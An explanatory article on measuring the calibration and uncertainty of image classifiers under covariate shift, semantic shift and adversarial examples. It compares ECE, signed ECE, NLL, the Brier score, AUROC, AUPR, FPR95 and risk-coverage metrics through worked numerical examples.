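# Calibrated uncertainty of deep networks on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

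## What are calibration, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It usually also returns its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the label is to be correct. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of all the pictures it labels with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% get the right label.

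Developers usually check calibration on images that resemble the training data. In use, a classifier also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and sometimes adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Other parts of a system may act on the classifier's confidence, so it matters whether that confidence drops on such inputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure about an obstacle.

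### From an image to a confidence

CIFAR-10 is an image dataset that researchers in this field often use. It holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, according to the dataset page of Krizhevsky, one of its creators. There are ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) with 6,000 images each, and the standard split has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so a classifier receives a photograph of a cat as a list of 3,072 numbers.

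A deep network passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last hidden layer produces the features, a list of numbers that describes the image in a form where the classes are easier to tell apart. From the features the output layer computes ten scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities, and the largest probability is the confidence:

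$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \max_k p_k .$$

Suppose the cat logit is 5, the dog logit is 3 and the other eight are 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to 176.5. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and less than 0.01 for every other class. The predicted class is "cat" and the confidence is 0.84.

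The ten probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also always sum to one, and there is no output for "none of these", so even for a photograph of a teapot, the network divides all the probability among animals and vehicles.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is normally minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class, averaged over the training images. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

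### Calibration

Write $X$ for a random image, $Y$ for its true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p.$$

In words: among 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct, and likewise at every other level.

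The probability in this definition is defined over a joint distribution of images and labels, so calibration depends on both the model and the population of inputs. The same network can be well calibrated on one population and badly overconfident on another.

Calibration also describes reliability only on average. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and she cannot learn that from average reliability. Calibration does not make a classifier useful either. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. On CIFAR-10, such a model would give each class 10% every time and be right 10% of the time.

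Confidence is continuous, so hardly any two images have exactly the same value, and the definition cannot be checked directly on a finite test set. The usual substitute is a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and plots the accuracy in each bin, the share of correct predictions, against confidence. For a calibrated model, the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 is 15 percentage points too low. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from a handful of images. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

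A 2017 study by Guo and colleagues made calibration a popular topic. It compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training: a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, after which raising its confidence can lower the loss further. The result applies to networks of that time and to test images from the same distribution as the training images, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

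### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A blurred image of a cat and an image of a house number are both out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they call for different behaviour because only the cat belongs to one of the classifier's classes, which are all animals or vehicles.

Blur is an example of covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the relation between an input and its correct label unchanged. The correct label is therefore still one of the classifier's classes. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, so every label the classifier can give is wrong. In terms of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and thereby $P(X)$ as well (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Generalized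 Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). According to the same paper, much of the literature on "OOD detection" is about semantic shift only.

Covariate shift and semantic shift can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes. Its example of covariate shift is driving at night, and its example of semantic shift is a bicycle seen by a system that has no bicycle class. For that system, a bicycle at night would involve both shifts.

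The standard test set for covariate shift is CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of distortion from that work, including Gaussian blur, each at five intensities, which makes 80 distorted versions of the test set. The images keep their original labels, so one can draw a reliability diagram at every intensity. Ideally, confidence falls in step with accuracy.

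SVHN, the Street View House Numbers dataset, is a common choice for semantic shift. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) built it from Google Street View photographs in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Of its more than 600,000 digits, 73,257 are for training, 26,032 are for testing, and the rest are easier extras. The cropped digits measure 32 by 32 pixels, the same as CIFAR-10 images, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can take them without resizing, though every label it gives them is wrong. With no true label to compare against, Ovadia and colleagues could report only the distribution of confidences, which should ideally be low.

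SVHN is an easy case because its house numbers are easy to tell apart from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Semantic shift can be much subtler. According to Krizhevsky's page, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a pickup is therefore a semantic shift for CIFAR-10, although most people would accept "truck" as its label. A method that separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 may well fail on pickups.

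### Adversarial examples

Blur and house numbers arise without regard to the classifier. An attacker starts from the classifier and searches for an input on which it fails. Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, $\theta$ the weights of the network, $L$ the loss, and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds to the image. In the now standard formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, that is

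$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the changes within the limit form the ball of radius $\epsilon$. If the network misclassifies the resulting image, that image is an adversarial example. A sufficiently robust network would classify even the worst image in the ball correctly. The radius is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label, and how good a proxy it is depends on the data.

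Two methods for solving this problem are common in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

Neither attack is certain to find the maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients of the loss would not do much better. Higher isolated peaks remain possible, so a network that withstands PGD is not proven safe.

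*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes have an effect. If the sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The change to each pixel value stays at $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of pixel values, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

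Goodfellow and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, letting pixel values change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes the dataset as grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. A maxout network, a type of neural network current at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.1 on preprocessed images, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These early networks had no defence, but the results show that confidence can far exceed accuracy.

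Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift. This fits the definition, since the correct label has not changed, but the grouping is slightly misleading. A corruption such as blur is the same for every network, whereas an attacker tailors the change to a particular network. Good calibration on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence about behaviour under attack.

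### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would give each answer 50% in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, but no record of past flips would settle the next one. A tiny, smudged photograph that could show a cat or a dog mainly causes aleatoric uncertainty. For an unfamiliar object, epistemic uncertainty should be large.

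A single softmax output cannot separate the two, so the usual method compares several predictions for the same input, for instance from several networks. It relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: zero bits for a certain outcome, one bit for a fifty-fifty choice. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the split in its common form:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

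Here $\Theta$ stands for the weights, which vary from one prediction to the next, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and $\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}$ is an average over the weights. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions differ. If one network gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, and another gives the reverse, their average is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of one bit. Each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits count as epistemic. If both networks had given each class 0.5, the total would again be one bit, all of it aleatoric.

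The split depends on the model, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the data has one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The overlap looked like irreducible chance but came from a missing measurement. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

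Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have come to cover several distinct quantities, and that the entropy terms above are only estimates, sometimes very poor ones, of how much uncertainty more data would remove. They also consider it misleading to say, as Kendall and Gal did in an influential 2017 paper, that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. If they are right, a score labelled "epistemic" may not rise on a house number, so this has to be tested.

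### Three kinds of model

The softmax baseline is a single ordinary network whose largest softmax probability serves as its confidence. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different random initial weights. A Gaussian-process output layer replaces the last layer's fixed weighted sums of the features with a probability distribution over functions of those features, so each score has a variance as well as a mean. The best-known network of this kind, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), is meant to become more uncertain as inputs get farther from the training data.

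## Which metrics measure the quality of a confidence?

Reliability diagrams are hard to compare across many models and test sets, so papers usually condense each one into a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), an introduction to the field, still describes ECE as the metric that papers commonly report. ECE measures only part of what we want from a confidence, and it can be misleading even about that part.

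### Expected calibration error

ECE uses the bins of the reliability diagram, often 15 of equal width. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, with $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ for the accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ for the average confidence in bin $B_m$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images. On 600 of them, its mean confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90. On the other 400, its mean confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.60. If each group fills one bin, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the confidence is off by 7 percentage points on average. If blurring the images leaves the confidences unchanged but lowers the accuracies to 0.60 and 0.35, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows to 0.35 in both bins, so ECE rises to 0.35.

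Because of the absolute value, ECE would also be 0.35 for a model whose confidence was 35 points too low. Signed ECE leaves the absolute value out. In the form that Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) use in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, it is

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr),$$

which gives −0.07 before the blur and −0.35 after it. A negative value means overconfidence. Some papers subtract the other way round: in *ProSelfLC* (2022), a positive value means overconfidence.

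The bins don't affect the result, because the sum always equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence (0.78 − 0.85 in the example). Signed ECE therefore avoids the problems of binning, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the second group had an accuracy of 0.775, its underconfidence would exactly offset the first group's overconfidence, giving a signed ECE of 0 but an ECE of 0.06. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that signed ECE is never larger in size than ECE, and that when they differ in size, the model is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Seligmann and colleagues report both, which seems right, although the two were usually very close in size in their experiments because most models erred in one direction almost everywhere.

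For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. In the example, it is 0.10 before the blur. It is noisy because a bin with a handful of images can determine it.

### What is wrong with ECE?

Averaging within a bin can hide errors. In a bin from 0.9 to 1.0, half of the predictions might have confidence 0.92 and all be correct, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are correct 90% of the time. Every confidence is 8 points off, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its gap is zero.

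Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data binning can only lower the measured error. They also showed that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Their practical example was a VGG16 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after a standard correction of its confidences. With 15 bins the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They measured the square root of the mean squared gap, and report the same pattern for ECE.)

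With little data, the estimate can instead be too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9. It gets 90 right on average, but chance moves the count by about three either way, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.024. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences distributed like those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Across a million samples of 200 predictions each, the 15-bin estimate systematically showed a large calibration error.

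This bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it makes well-calibrated models harder to tell apart. Roelofs and colleagues also compared three methods for correcting confidences on each of ten networks. The best method according to the usual ECE matched the best according to their closest estimate of the true error for only three networks, compared with seven for a less biased version of ECE.

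Equal-width bins worsen the problem because modern networks are confident about most images. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues report in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that one or two bins typically contribute most of the measured calibration error. They recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and so do Roelofs and colleagues.

ECE also uses only the probability of the predicted class. This is enough for a system that acts on the top label alone, but not for a doctor who wants to know whether a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer is really 10%. Nixon and colleagues propose the adaptive calibration error, which covers all $K$ classes and sorts the probabilities for each class into $R$ bins of equal size:

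$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(r,k)-\mathrm{conf}(r,k)\bigr| .$$

With many classes, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero, and together they can outweigh the rest. One variant therefore drops probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

The choice of metric changes conclusions. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out images in the same bin. On ImageNet it cut ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning optimizes nearly the same quantity that ECE measures, so its low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration. They also ranked ten models per dataset under many variants of calibration error. The average rank correlation between variants, where 1 means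 identical rankings, ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST. A small difference in ECE between two methods may vanish or reverse under another reasonable definition of calibration error.

More fundamentally, a model that always outputs the class frequencies gets a perfect ECE without using the image. On a finite sample it can even score better than a model that outputs the true probabilities, as Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) explain in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Suppose the true chance of rain varies from day to day between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a calibration error close to zero. A forecaster who gives each day's exact chance never repeats a number, so without bins each day forms its own group, in which it rained either 0% or 100% of the time. This forecaster's calibration error is therefore at least 1/3.

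Binning reduces this effect but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Forecasting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while forecasting 1 gives only 0.30. Absolute error is therefore not proper, because it encourages exaggeration.

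The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the usual training loss computed on test data, is proper:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

In the rain example, forecasting the true probability of 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. A uniform guess over ten classes has an NLL of $\log 10$, or 2.30. A model with an NLL above 2.30 on CIFAR-10 therefore does worse than a guess that ignores the image, even though that guess has a perfect ECE on the test set.

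If the true class probabilities for an image are $q_k$ and the model reports $p_k$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \log q_k}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{avoidable}} .$$

The avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model reports the true probabilities $q$. Nobody knows $q$ for real images, so an NLL of 0.3 could come from a poor model on clear images or an excellent one on ambiguous images. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore built *ProbabilityBench*, a set of simulated text tasks with known class probabilities, where they can compute the avoidable part directly. They also tested a calibration measure that looks for errors within subgroups, and it gave even the true probabilities a positive estimated error at every sample size they tried.

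NLL depends heavily on the few worst predictions. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 999 images and 0.000001 on one more. That one image adds 13.8 to the total NLL and more than doubles the average, from 0.010 to 0.024. Such a heavy penalty is appropriate when confident errors do serious harm, but it also means a few mislabelled test images can dominate the result.

A network's probabilities, as measured by NLL, can also get worse while its accuracy improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period when its test NLL rose.

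The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. For one image, it is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a vector of zeros and a one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[y=k]\bigr)^2 .$$

The image with probabilities of 0.84 for cat and 0.11 for dog has a Brier score of 0.04 if it shows a cat and 1.49 if it shows a dog. A uniform guess over ten classes scores 0.90. The worst possible score is 2, so one terrible prediction cannot dominate the average. Some papers, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, divide the score by the number of classes, which gives the uniform guess a score of 0.09.

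The Brier score hardly penalizes errors about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand cases and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the expected squared error for that event rises by only about 0.000001, while the expected log loss rises by about 0.006.

An advantage of the Brier score is that it splits into interpretable parts: uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. The split is simplest for a yes-or-no event, such as whether the predicted label is correct. Let group $g$ contain a share $w_g$ of the images, all with confidence $c_g$, and let $a_g$ be the accuracy in the group and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. The average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is then

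$$\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} .$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how well the confidences separate high-accuracy images from low-accuracy ones. Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE and, despite its name, is better when lower. For the 1,000 images above, assuming that every image has its group's mean confidence, the parts are as follows.

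| | Ordinary images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.172 | 0.250 |
| Resolution | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Reliability | 0.006 | 0.123 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.358 |

The score worsens by 0.202. Of this, 0.117 comes from worse calibration and 0.078 from the fall in accuracy to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. On ordinary images, the model also scores better than a constant forecast of 0.78, which would score 0.172. ECE ranks the two in the opposite order, with 0.07 for the model and 0 for the constant forecast.

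NLL and the Brier score each combine accuracy and calibration in one number, so a more accurate model can score better even if it is less well calibrated. A comparison of models therefore also needs ECE or the score's reliability term, which measure calibration separately. ECE alone is not enough because it does not measure whether the confidences are informative.

### Repairs to ECE

The simplest fix keeps the bins and corrects for the noise. Kumar and colleagues borrowed an estimator of the squared calibration error from weather forecasting. It subtracts the gap expected by chance, and they showed that it needs far fewer samples. Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which uses equal-sized bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the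 number of bins that minimizes its bound on the bias. This number grows with the cube root of the sample size. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the cube root of 10,000 is about 22, so the usual 15 bins are at least a reasonable order of magnitude for it.

Berta, Braun and colleagues removed the bins altogether in 2026. *V-ECE*, the name of both their paper and their estimator, starts from the idea that a model is miscalibrated to the extent that correcting its confidences would improve its score. One fits a correction $\hat g$ on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest. For the absolute error that ECE targets, all that counts is whether the correction moves each confidence up or down. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

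$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(\hat p_i)-\hat p_i\bigr)\,(c_i-\hat p_i).$$

V-ECE tends to understate the error because a correction that moves some confidences the wrong way lowers V-ECE on average. It also gives separate numbers for overconfidence and underconfidence, so the two don't cancel out as they can in signed ECE.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 344 classifiers, drawing new labels from a known distribution so that they knew the true calibration error. V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for checking the whole probability vector in problems with more than two classes. For two classes and absolute error, it was statistically tied with plain ECE on 15 equal-sized bins. Checking the top label is a two-class problem (right or wrong), so ECE with equal-sized bins remains a defensible choice. The data were tabular, however, so image classifiers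 might behave differently.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, also avoid bins. Their rankECE sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies the error of each one by the error of its neighbour, and averages the products:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(c_i-\hat p_i)(c_{i+1}-\hat p_{i+1}).$$

The rankECE metric sorts predictions by confidence and averages the product of neighbouring predictions' errors, where each error is correctness (0 or 1) minus confidence. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the model is calibrated there, both errors average zero, and so does their product. If it is overconfident by 0.1, both errors average −0.1 and the product averages 0.01. With enough data, rankECE converges to the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it has no settings to tune. On four sentiment classifiers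 for product reviews, it came closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews.

However, it can be noisy on small samples. In the example of 1,000 images, the squared gap is 0.0055, but by Chatterjee and Barber's formula, chance alone would move the estimate for a calibrated model by about 0.004. The signed ECE of −0.07 is more than six standard deviations from zero on the same data, so this simpler metric detects an overall bias more easily.

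No estimator of calibration error works for every model, however large the sample, because accuracy could jump up and down between any two confidences in the data, as Chatterjee and Barber state in a theorem. All these repairs assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which is plausible for most trained networks but impossible to verify from the sample.

Hartline and colleagues address the advantage of constant forecasts with an averaged two-bin error. For each threshold between 0 and 1, this measure splits the predictions into two bins, squares the sum of the errors in each bin, adds the two squares and divides by $n^2$. It then averages the results over all thresholds. The expected error is the sum of two terms, one that is zero for the true probabilities and one that no forecast can change, so no forecast has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. A constant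 forecast at the base rate is still calibrated, and its error still shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so identifying informative forecasters still requires a proper scoring rule.

### Ranking metrics for unfamiliar inputs

ECE, NLL and the Brier score all need a correct label, and none of CIFAR-10's classes is correct for an image of a house number. For such inputs, researchers usually test whether the model is more uncertain than it is on in-distribution inputs. The uncertainty score can be one minus the confidence, and a detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold.

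The standard summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty $u$ than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(u(X_{\text{out}}) > u(X_{\text{in}})\bigr) + \tfrac12 \Pr\bigl(u(X_{\text{out}}) = u(X_{\text{in}})\bigr).$$

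Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since only the order of the scores matters, AUROC contains no information about calibration. Suppose a model sees 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images and its confidence takes only three values:

| Confidence | Familiar images | Accuracy on them | Unfamiliar images | Tenth root of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.99 |
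| 0.6 | 500 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0 | – | 500 | 0.91 |

ECE is 0 on the familiar images, and the AUROC is 0.775. Replacing each confidence with its tenth root preserves their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.775, but ECE rises to 0.22. A system that accepts any image with confidence above 0.9 would then accept every image, including the unfamiliar ones.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number to correct confidence after training, is not quite a rescaling of this kind because, with more than two classes, its effect on the confidence also depends on the other logits. Two images whose other logits differ can change order when ranked by confidence, so AUROC may change somewhat.

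AUROC also doesn't show how a detector performs when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs (its recall) and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is below 2%.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes precision over all levels of recall, so it depends on the mix of inputs. A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives. With the full test sets of CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) and SVHN (26,032), that share is 0.72 if the SVHN images count as positives and 0.28 if the CIFAR-10 images do. An AUPR of 0.8 is therefore barely better than chance in the first case but clearly better in the second. AUPR values are comparable only between papers that use the same mix and positive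 class.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. If unfamiliar inputs are the positives, the threshold is set to flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector also flags. Some papers instead treat familiar inputs as the positives, set the threshold to accept 95% of them, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts.

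The two conventions can give very different numbers. In the table, 20% of the unfamiliar images have the highest confidence, so catching 95% of them means flagging every image, and FPR95 is 100%. Under the other convention, the threshold accepts images with a confidence of 0.6 or above, which includes half of the unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR95 shows the hard cases that AUROC's averaging hides, but it depends on a small part of the data and reflects only one threshold.

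### Risk-coverage curves

Selective prediction means answering only when uncertainty is below a threshold and abstaining otherwise. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the usual definitions of coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those answers (normally the error rate). In the example of 1,000 ordinary images, answering only the 600 confident ones gives a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0.10, while answering all of them gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.22.

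The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for all thresholds. The area under it is the average, over $i$ from 1 to $n$, of the error rate among the $i$ most confident of the $n$ predictions, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes. A lower area is better, and a model can lower it by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors lower in confidence. Rescaling the confidence does not change the area, just as it does not change AUROC.

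The area depends strongly on errors at the very top of the order. If the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong, it counts in every one of the averages, including the first few, where it makes up most or all of the risk. It adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a different vertical axis: the share of all inputs on which the model answers and is wrong. An error at the top then counts about twice as much as one in the middle. With $a$ for accuracy and $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ for the probability that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one, the new area is

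$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

The example has an accuracy of 0.78 and an $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ of 0.71, which gives an area of 0.074. This area is the chance of an undetected error, averaged over all levels of coverage.

A risk-coverage curve describes only the test set it was computed on. A developer who wants an error rate of at most 10% could choose a confidence threshold of 0.9 using the ordinary images, since the model answers 600 of them at that threshold and gets 10% of those wrong. At the same threshold, the model also answers 600 of the blurred images, but gets 40% of those wrong.

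## What does calibration mean when no label is right or an attacker chose the input?

Blurred images still have correct labels, so a developer can find out that a confidence threshold has failed on them. But a photograph of a house number has no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten classes. Accuracy on such photographs is zero at every confidence level, so the usual definition of calibration requires a confidence of zero. A softmax network cannot output that, because the largest of ten probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.1. This minimum is higher when there are fewer classes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a dog-or-cat classifier, whose confidence cannot fall below 0.5, receiving a picture of a monkey.

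With zero accuracy in every bin, ECE reduces to the mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i .$$

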